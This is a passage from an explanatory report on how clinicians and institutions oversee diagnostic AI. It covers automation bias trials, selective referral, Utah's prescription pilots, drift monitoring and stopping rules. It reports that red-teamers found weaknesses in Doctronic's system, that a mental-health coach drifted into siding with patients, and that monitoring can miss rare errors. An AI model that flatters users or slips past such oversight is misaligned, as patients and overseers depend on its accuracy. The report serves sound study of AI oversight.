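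Even so, experts often advise clinicians to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's findings give this some support, as it reported greater deference to AI advice when that advice came first.

The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate a clinician's initial judgement from the final decision. Clinicians who assess a case before seeing the AI's answer can form an independent judgement, but they may still abandon it once they see that answer, as some did in the heart-sound study. The design therefore also has to change what happens when the clinician and the AI disagree.

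In the earlier example, the AI gets 50 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, the clinician is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The clinician's independent diagnosis would be right in about 25 of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong. If the clinician then gives in to the AI four times out of five, only 5 of those 25 errors get corrected. If the software instead sends every disagreement to a second clinician, that clinician reviews all 25, along with about 75 cases in which the AI was right. At ten minutes each, those 100 reviews would take nearly 17 hours. The second clinician would also need to see both diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI, or they could defer to the AI too.

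Judging first also takes time. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), researchers discussed ways to reduce bias with six ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital that uses AI to help assess eye images. The ophthalmologists liked forming their own assessment without outside influence, but said they would spend longer on each image and lose the efficiency the AI had brought. A hospital might therefore require clinicians to judge first only in a sample of cases, or where a mistake would be serious. The recorded diagnoses would also provide the clinicians' half of the data for an audit of joint errors.

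### Showing which answers look doubtful

A clinician who cannot tell which AI answers are doubtful has to check them all equally carefully. In a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a way to direct attention to the doubtful ones. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training to two groups, both of which worked on six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

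The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Each of their recommendations carried an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green label. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the scores of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

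That figure averages three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice, and a hospital needs to know the effect on each type. The signals may have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong and made no difference when it was right. The average would be the same if they raised scores by 19 points when the advice was wrong but lowered them by 4 points when it was right, because physicians had become too suspicious.

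The difference between these two possibilities matters in practice, where most advice is right. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the first would raise the average score by about 0.8 points (0.05 × 15), while the second would lower it by nearly 3 points (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 4). The signals could still be worthwhile if the errors they caught were much more serious than the ones they caused.

The traffic light is also a form of AI-to-AI checking, so it can fail when the models share a mistake. The researchers deliberately put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, which probably made them easier for the three other models to spot than ChatGPT's own errors. A physician who has learned to rely on the light might also check a green-lit answer less carefully than one who has no light.

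The trial also tested both signals together, so it can't show whether the benchmark score helped. Still, this is the most encouraging result for any of these designs. Half of the advice was flawed, the researchers assigned the signals at random, and reviewers who didn't know each physician's group found better reasoning in the answers of physicians who saw the signals.

### Letting the AI ask and the physician decide

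Google's g-AMIE interviews the patient but leaves the diagnosis and treatment for a physician to approve. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

1. The AI asks the patient about their symptoms and history by text. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks more questions to tell them apart, and gives the patient a summary to correct.
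2. Before each reply reaches the patient, another AI agent checks it for a diagnosis or any other advice specific to that patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply.
3. After the interview, the system writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. The note covers what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the proposed plan.
4. A physician later opens a screen that shows the transcript, note and message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

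The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview but must approve any diagnosis before the patient receives it. The transcript lets the physician check the note against what the patient said, but it can't show how the patient would have answered questions the AI didn't ask.

The researchers tested this with actors who played 60 scripted patients. Each actor repeated the same scenario with g-AMIE, a primary care physician early in independent practice, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice and then write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the quality.

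An automated grader rated g-AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the primary care physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. g-AMIE also covered 64% of the scenarios' warning signs, while the physicians covered 40% and the other group 52%. The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. But both comparison groups were doing an unfamiliar task designed around an AI, and Vedadi and colleagues caution that the results don't show how well these clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

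Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than holding a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so this was not a randomised comparison. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

#### What the reviewers changed

Independent raters judged that the physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses more often when a clinician had written the draft, in 12 cases for the primary care physicians and 10 for the other group. The break-even rule would predict this pattern if g-AMIE's drafts were better. Chance could also partly explain it, because unusually good drafts have more room to get worse than better.

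The raters also thought that the reviewers failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. For example, a reviewer might approve a message that should have told the patient to go to hospital.

However, reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, which they could check against the transcript, and their edits tended to improve the advice on follow-up. Some edits shortened the note by removing the AI's reasons for its diagnoses, and raters may have marked the result down even though the diagnosis was the same. The reviewers also had no special training for the task and could not question the patient directly from the screen, so a better design might produce better reviews.

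The experiment supports letting an AI take the history and draft the note, at least for simulated patients who communicate by text. It is much weaker evidence that the physician's approval makes the diagnosis safer.

#### A physician watching live

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient had a text conversation with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses before their clinician had reviewed them, so the safeguard was instead a physician who watched the entire conversation through a shared screen.

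The supervising physician had to stop the conversation if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations. In three cases the supervisor spoke to the patient during or after the conversation. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected the AI after it described a past operation as upcoming.

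This is reassuring, but 100 conversations without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people seeking mental health help. The researchers also did not plant any dangerous errors, so the study did not test whether supervisors would notice one. Live supervision may suit the first trials of a system, but it saves no physician time because it occupies a physician for every conversation.

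The study also shows that a planned check can fail to happen. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed after these visits, clinicians said they had not had a chance to review either one.

### Sending only some cases to a person

If the AI sends a clinician 200 cases instead of 1,000, the clinician can spend five times as long on each. Sending fewer cases works best if the AI's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. In the invented example below, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A clinician who reviews every case corrects 40% of the errors they see, while one who reviews only 200 corrects 60%. Both wrongly change 2% of the correct answers they see.

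| Cases the clinician reviews | AI errors among them | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors nobody looks at | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 49 |
| 200, if the AI is a good judge of its own errors | 35 | 21 | about 3 | 15 | about 32 |
| 200, if it is a poor judge | 15 | 9 | about 4 | 35 | about 45 |

Both versions of selective review leave fewer errors than reviewing everything, mainly because the clinician sees fewer correct answers and so wrongly changes fewer of them. But the clinician doesn't see the errors the AI was most confident about, and some of those could be very serious. A more skilled clinician would not help those patients. A hospital could have clinicians review a random sample of the confident answers to estimate how many are wrong, but that would directly protect only the patients in the sample.

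In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how clinicians respond when an AI leaves part of a decision to them. The 259 participants, from nine US states, decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and an AI estimated the likelihood of each.

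Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". On decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI but only 50% when they saw the prediction. Withholding the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy.

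But clinicians also left more conditions untreated when the AI deferred than when they worked without it. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice before. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues point out that leaving such a condition untreated may be more harmful than treating a patient unnecessarily. A design that improves overall accuracy could therefore be worse for patients.

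The researchers also knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. In a hospital, the AI would have to use its own uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold, so clinicians would still see some wrong ones made with high confidence. The results therefore show how clinicians react to a nearly ideal referral system, but they do not show how well a real AI would choose which cases to refer.

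### Lessons from aviation

Pilots have supervised automation for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and airline safety specialists, describes what can go wrong. On Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in 2013, the pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control the plane's speed and did not realise they had set it incorrectly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air and crashed in San Francisco.

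Airlines kept automation but made pilots practise without it. They encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Pilots also record figures such as altitude and remaining fuel at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan, which gives them a reason to keep paying attention while the automation works.

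Ong and colleagues propose that hospitals adopt similar practices, including a minimum amount of work without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced breaks from using it. They do not report any trial of these practices in medicine.

The comparison with aviation has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Patients vary much more than aircraft of the same model, and aviation has stronger central institutions to enforce its rules. Automatic landing systems also have defined limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and can warn pilots when something is wrong. A false diagnosis from a language model may read as fluently as a correct one. Practising how to respond to alarms would not teach a clinician to notice an error that doesn't set one off.

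#### Regular practice without AI

Working without AI could help clinicians keep their skills, and it would show whether they were losing them. The colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill experienced doctors lose, so it isn't clear how much of this practice they need. Ong and colleagues note that Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly, which suggests that this is practical.

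If the AI helps doctors find more disease, as it helped the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial find more polyps, taking it away could harm real patients. Where possible, clinicians could practise on old scans with known diagnoses instead, so no current patient would lose the AI's help. That wouldn't work as well for hands-on skills such as moving a colonoscope.

#### Planted errors

A hospital can also add cases with deliberately wrong AI answers to a clinician's workload and see how many the clinician catches. The experiments on automation bias already measure overreliance this way. Doing it routinely might keep clinicians alert, since they would know an error could appear at any time.

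In the earlier example, a clinician reviews 100 cases a day from an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, so the clinician sees one real error every ten working days. If the hospital plants one wrong answer a day, the clinician sees eleven errors in that time. This adds about two minutes of work a day. After 100 days, a clinician who caught 40 of the 100 planted errors would have an estimated catch rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. Waiting for 100 real errors would take 1,000 working days, and someone would have to identify them all.

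Planted errors could also make clinicians too suspicious. If planting errors raised the catch rate for real errors from 20% to 50%, it would prevent only 0.3 errors per 1,000 cases. Wrongly changing one more correct answer in those 1,000 cases would outweigh that gain, unless the real errors were much more serious. The planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, and the software would need to remove them before they could affect a patient's care. No trial described here tested whether planting errors every day keeps clinicians alert for months.

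#### Protected review time

A hospital could set a minimum time for each review or limit the number of cases per shift. The argument for this is strong when clinicians have no time to open the transcript, as happened at the Boston clinic. But time alone is not enough. In the first Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had over 12 minutes per case.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) measured how often a wrong AI estimate led someone to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Participants estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with AI. A hospital could use the same measure to test whether more review time helps, by comparing clinicians who have two minutes per case with clinicians who have five. It should also count how many of the AI's errors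 each group corrects, because the extra time is worth paying for only if it improves decisions.

### How strong is the evidence for each design?

The ranking below gives the most weight to randomised tests of whether a design helps clinicians handle wrong AI advice. A design can rank low because the evidence is poor or because good evidence shows little benefit.

| Rank | Design | Best evidence | Main weakness |
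|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signals that show which answers look doubtful | Qazi and colleagues: scores rose by 7.6 points in a randomised trial where half the advice was flawed | Effects on right and wrong advice may differ; other models may share natural errors |
| 2 | Sending selected decisions to a clinician | Jabbour and colleagues: withholding wrong predictions recovered some accuracy | More missed treatment; researchers already knew which predictions were wrong |
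| 3 | Structured comparison of the clinician's and AI's opinions | Everett and colleagues: both orders beat the usual reference sources | No planted errors, so no direct test of review |
| 4 | AI interview followed by a physician's approval | Vedadi and colleagues: better drafts than clinicians wrote under the same rules | Physicians' edits more often harmed than improved the AI's diagnoses |
| 5 | Live supervision | Brodeur and colleagues: no conversation needed stopping | No comparison group; uses a physician for every conversation |
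| 6 | Judging first, with no other change | Schlicker and colleagues: no overall benefit | Clinicians can still abandon a correct answer |
| 7 | Planted errors, protected time and unaided practice | Experience from aviation and indirect evidence from medicine | Little or no direct testing as a routine safeguard |

Some of these designs could work better together. For example, a clinician could record a diagnosis first, and the software could then send any case where it disagrees to a colleague. A trial of that combination would need to include correct and incorrect AI advice at realistic rates and report the results for each separately. It would also need to include real patients, as only the Boston study did.

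## Where has the case-by-case check been dropped, and what replaces it?

Some health services already let an AI act without a clinician's review of each case, or have removed one of two reviewers. They rely instead on evidence about the system as a whole, gathered in trials before release and through monitoring afterwards, and on strict limits to what the AI may do. Breast and eye screening are the clearest diagnostic examples. Insulin dosing and prescription renewal are treatment, but they show how developers and regulators set the limits.

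### One radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The numbers of cancers found and of readings come from an earlier report on the trial (Hernström and colleagues, 2025).

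| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' readings | 44% fewer | |

*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They matter most here because they include the cancers that everyone overlooked. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in interval cancers but doesn't show that the AI reduced them.

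The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists may have caught some dangerous cancers early, but others may have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two.

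MASAI compared the two complete arrangements and counted the cancers that emerged later. It did not measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected, but it didn't need to. Its figures include any cancer that the single reader missed by trusting a low risk score too much, provided the cancer was diagnosed within two years. This makes the trial much better evidence than an experiment with written cases. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports removing one of two human readers and provides little evidence for removing both.

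### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a device that checks for this damage without a doctor's interpretation. Staff at a primary care practice photograph the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient returns for another test in 12 months.

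The device can also return no result if the photographs are too poor to analyse. Staff then take new ones, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If that fails too, the patient goes to a specialist.

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of an independent reading centre that had more detailed images. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, above the preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%. It gave a result for 96.1% of patients.

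Suppose a practice tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. The device finds 87 of them, misses 13 and refers about 84 others unnecessarily. It can decline to give a result when photographs are poor, but that doesn't help the 13, because their photographs were good enough and the software misread them. Their main protection is the next test, since the disease usually progresses slowly. Specialists examine everyone the device refers, so they correct its false alarms.

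Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and a test during an ordinary appointment can reach some of them. Thirteen misses in 100 would be hard to defend if every patient would otherwise have seen a specialist.

### Limits that clinicians set in advance

UpDoc, which the Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, adjusts patients' insulin doses within limits that clinicians set in advance. In an invented example, a clinician might allow it to raise a patient's daily dose by two units at a time, up to 40 units, and require it to stop and call the clinic after any low blood sugar reading. The AI could not order 400 units, whatever it concluded about the patient, but it could still choose 38 when 30 would have been better. The clinician therefore has to set limits within which a mistake would do little harm.

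### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a gradual withdrawal of the clinician's check. Under an agreement with the state, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot covers 191 common drugs. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It asks about side effects and changes in health, and refers doubtful cases to a physician.

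For now, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the next phase, the AI could send renewals directly. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the original plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that the company will check a 10% sample in the second phase.

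The state has since tightened the threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move. Under the old rule, the AI could have qualified by renewing mostly one kind of drug and then been given the same freedom with drugs it had rarely renewed. But even if none of the 250 renewals in a group caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%.

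#### What the early results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

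For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and the reviewing physician would want more information before approving about 65 of them. A second physician reviewed these disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI. Both physicians wanted more information in about 22 of the 720 (3%). If the AI had sent all 720 straight to the pharmacy and physicians had later checked a random 10%, they would have seen only about two of those 22.

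The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found weaknesses, but the office thinks the safeguards protect typical users.

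The agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and they judged each renewal on information the AI had collected, so they could have missed whatever it failed to ask about. Automation bias would also raise the agreement rate, so careless reviewing could help persuade the state that reviewers are no longer needed. In a better test, some physicians would interview the patient themselves and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The state has started an independent evaluation, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, lists outside validation of the company's data among the changes to the pilot.

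The board had asked the state to stop the pilot, writing that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment of, for example, side effects and interactions with other drugs. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that the head of the board learned of the launch from the news, and that none of the five people overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state kept the pilot but removed butalbital and flecainide from it, and set up a working group with the board.

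In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. The pilot's initial term ended that month, and the state must make a new decision to extend it. The published results therefore come from a system that included a clinician's check, and it is still unknown how safe the renewals would be without one.

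#### From renewals to a diagnosis

A newer Utah pilot does involve diagnosis, though of a minor condition. Nolla Health's app assesses mild to moderate acne from photographs and the patient's medical history, then prescribes a cream or gel. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physicians review an AI app's acne prescriptions. They check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. They review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them, and after that they check at least 10% each month. The app can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it has missed none of its mandatory stops. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians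 then go back to reviewing every prescription.

These conditions are much clearer than a general promise of oversight. But 95 agreements in the first 100 cases would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%. That uncertainty is tolerable for acne creams because their risk is low, but the same result would be a poor reason to let an AI diagnose chest pain.

### How to oversee a whole system

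Suppose a hospital wants an AI to clear chest X-rays without a radiologist. The hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a week, and 10 of them show diseases the AI looks for. The AI flags 100 for a radiologist, including nine of those 10, and clears the other 900. One patient a week therefore goes home with a missed disease.

Before starting any of this, the hospital would want a trial comparing patients' results with and without the AI, as MASAI did. Such trials are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the United States by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

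Good trial results from elsewhere may not apply to this hospital's scanners and patients, so the next step is a *silent run*. The AI analyses the hospital's own X-rays in the background, while radiologists still read every X-ray without seeing its results. The hospital then compares the AI's answers with the patients' eventual diagnoses. It would take ten weeks to collect 100 diseased patients. If the AI found 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 83% to 94%. The hospital could also use the same cases to check for errors that the AI and the radiologists share.

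The hospital also has to define which X-rays the AI may clear. It might allow those of adults referred by general practitioners, but not those of children or patients in intensive care. The software should reject all other X-rays, because staff in a hurry may forget the rule.

#### Random audits

Once the AI is working alone, radiologists can read a random sample of the X-rays it has cleared, without knowing its answer. If they read 10% of the 900 it clears each week, at five minutes each, the audit takes seven and a half hours a week. But the AI misses only one patient a week, so the sample would include a missed patient about once every ten weeks, and the radiologist might not spot the disease either.

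To find rare misses, the hospital has to look for patients' later diagnoses, for example in cancer registries or emergency admission records. MASAI did this by counting interval cancers.

#### Drift

An AI can become less accurate after its release, for example because the hospital buys a new scanner, the population ages, or doctors start to order X-rays for different reasons. Researchers call this *drift*.

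The quickest way to look for drift is to count the AI's outputs. If it normally flags 100 X-rays a week, chance alone would nearly always keep the count between about 72 and 128. If a new scanner pushed the count to 150, the hospital would notice the change within a week. But if the AI's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would wrongly clear twice as many diseased patients while still flagging 99 X-rays a week, and nobody could tell that drop from chance.

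To detect that change, the hospital needs to know which patients turned out to be ill, and this information arrives slowly. Little research shows which monitoring methods work best, and *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

#### Stopping rules and the power to pause

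With a stopping rule, the hospital decides in advance which result would make it switch the AI off. Without one, managers may explain away each bad month. For example, the hospital could pause the AI if it had missed at least 16 of the last 100 patients with confirmed disease. An AI that still had 90% sensitivity would fail this test by chance about 4% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 80% would fail it about 87% of the time.

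Someone also needs the authority to act on the rule, and staff need to know who that is at night and at weekends. If the hospital in this example pauses the AI, radiologists have to read another 900 X-rays a week, which takes 75 hours at five minutes each. A hospital that has already cut its radiology staff may have nobody to do that work, and will be reluctant to pause the AI even when the rule requires it. The hospital therefore needs a fallback plan, such as a contract with outside radiologists, before it lets the AI work alone.

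### A working example from mental health

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, has used many of these measures for an AI coach that talks to patients between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes about ten months of use and 352,649 conversations. The coach is not supposed to diagnose anyone, so this tests the monitoring, not AI diagnosis.

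The scheme has three layers. Before release, psychologists define what the coach may do and write test conversations. In one, a simulated patient asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more medication than prescribed. Another language model scores the coach's replies, and the developers compare some of its scores with human ratings. Outside specialists also try to make the coach break its rules.

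While a patient talks to the coach, a separate model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the danger seems serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the patient's therapist, who decides whether the patient can use the coach again. Lesser concerns lead to questions about the patient's safety or advice to contact the therapist.

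After the conversation, another model scores its quality. Psychologists and social workers review some of the conversations, prioritizing safety alerts, low scores and unusually long exchanges. They also read a random sample of conversations the software has not flagged.

#### What the reviewers found

Reviewers judged conversations the software had flagged to be of lower quality about four times as often as those it had not. The flags therefore help reviewers decide what to read first, but the software may still miss most poor conversations. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and reviewers would judge 20% of those and 5% of the rest to be poor. The software would then catch 20 poor conversations and miss 45. Scult and colleagues don't report what share of conversations the software flagged, so readers can't calculate how many poor ones it missed.

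The reviewers also found two recurring faults. The safety model was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company changed the model's threshold. The coach also sided too readily with the patient in disputes with other people. Its memory held so much of the earlier conversation that its replies gradually shifted toward the patient's view, so the developers shortened the memory. Scult and colleagues report that both faults improved in later evaluations, but give no figures.

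A clinician who read one conversation at a time might have missed both patterns. A supportive reply to someone who has argued with a friend looks reasonable by itself, and the problem becomes obvious only when a reviewer compares many conversations and sees that the coach agrees with almost everyone.

But the paper doesn't report how often the safety model missed a patient in danger, which is the most serious question. All five authors have ties to Grow Therapy, three of them as employees. The paper shows that a company can run such a scheme on a large scale and learn from it, but not that patients were as safe as they would have been with a clinician reading every conversation, which Scult and colleagues consider impractical.

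### The objections to monitoring

Monitoring usually finds harm after it has occurred. In the X-ray example, the hospital needs ten weeks to collect 100 diseased patients. If the AI's sensitivity has fallen to 80%, it misses about 20 of them instead of 10, so about ten more patients go home with a missed disease before the stopping rule can take effect. The real delay would be longer, because the hospital must first discover the diseases that the AI missed.

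Case-by-case review could have prevented some of those misses, if the radiologists had noticed them. A hospital that gives up this review accepts a risk to a few patients in exchange for benefits to others, such as faster results or more time with a radiologist. It can reduce the risk by starting with a small number of patients and expanding only after their outcomes are known, as Utah plans to do with acne.

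In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) object that monitoring also depends on the AI to recognise difficult cases and pass them on. They compare the human monitor to a school principal who hears about a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They think AI is much worse at identifying when it needs help than at answering examination questions. Their objection is strongest where people see only the cases the AI escalates. Reviewing a random sample of the other cases partly answers it, but a small sample contains few of the rare errors, as the X-ray audit shows.

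Many hospitals would also struggle to find staff to read the audit sample, trace patients' later diagnoses, investigate alarms and repeat the tests after each software update. Small hospitals also have too few patients. With 100 X-rays a week instead of 1,000, the hospital in the example would need about two years to collect 100 patients with the disease, and the software might have changed several times by then. Hospitals could pool their results, but that works only if they use the same version of the AI and agree on what counts as an error.

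There is some evidence that oversight lapses after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system. Yesil concludes that oversight disappears once the software goes live. However, Yesil doesn't name the review, and hospitals may carry out monitoring that the studies don't mention. Hospitals that want to replace case-by-case checks with monitoring should still have to show that the monitoring exists.

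### Would open-ended diagnosis qualify?

The uses that have dropped a check, or plan to, share several features. The table compares these uses with a language model that accepts any patient and can suggest any diagnosis.

| Use | What the AI decides | What happens in doubtful cases | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram | Two radiologists read it | Cancers diagnosed within two years |
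| Diabetic eye screening | Refer now or test again in a year | Poor photographs lead to a referral | Specialist examination or the next test |
| UpDoc | An insulin dose within a clinician's limits | The clinician's limits restrict the dose | Blood sugar readings |
| Doctronic | Whether to renew an existing prescription | A physician decides | Physicians' reviews, pharmacists' queries and reports of side effects |
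| Open-ended diagnosis | Any diagnosis | The model has to recognise its own doubt | Often late, at another hospital, or never |

The most important feature is probably that the eye device answers only one question, which let Abràmoff and colleagues test it on a few hundred patients. A language model might have to recognise 500 diseases. To estimate its sensitivity for each as precisely as in the silent run, a hospital would need about 100 patients with each disease, or 50,000 in all. For a disease that affects one patient in 10,000, it would have to follow a million patients to find 100. A high average score would not show that the model recognises rare diseases, because common illnesses could account for nearly all of the score.

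Doubtful cases are also harder to handle. Software can detect a blurred photograph or a patient under 18 with a simple rule, but no simple rule can identify an unusual heart attack that looks like indigestion. The language model would first have to identify it as a possibility. If the patient goes home and recovers, or dies somewhere else, the hospital may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong.

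Open-ended diagnosis by language models therefore lacks most of the features that make it reasonable to drop the check elsewhere. Utah's regulators make the same distinction, allowing a tool to diagnose only the conditions named in its agreement and stating that no pilot gives an "open-ended license to diagnose". They are also less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

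A developer could instead divide diagnosis into narrow tasks and test them one at a time. A language model might handle only sore throats in otherwise healthy adults, refer anyone with a warning sign, and go through the same kind of trial as the eye device. This could work for common, minor conditions, and the acne pilot is an early attempt. But patients don't arrive sorted into these groups, so someone first has to diagnose that a sore throat is nothing more serious.

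## Who requires the check, and who answers when it fails?

Where hospitals have kept the case-by-case check, it can determine whether a regulator examines the software before doctors use it, and it affects whom a patient can hold legally responsible for an error. The main American and European rules require that a clinician be able to review the AI's output, but they don't require proof that clinicians who review it catch its errors.

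### The American exemption

American device law does not require clinicians to check every AI output, as the authorisation of the eye-screening device shows. But some software is exempt from device regulation if clinicians can check its output. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traces this exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell exempt software without first showing the FDA that it is accurate.

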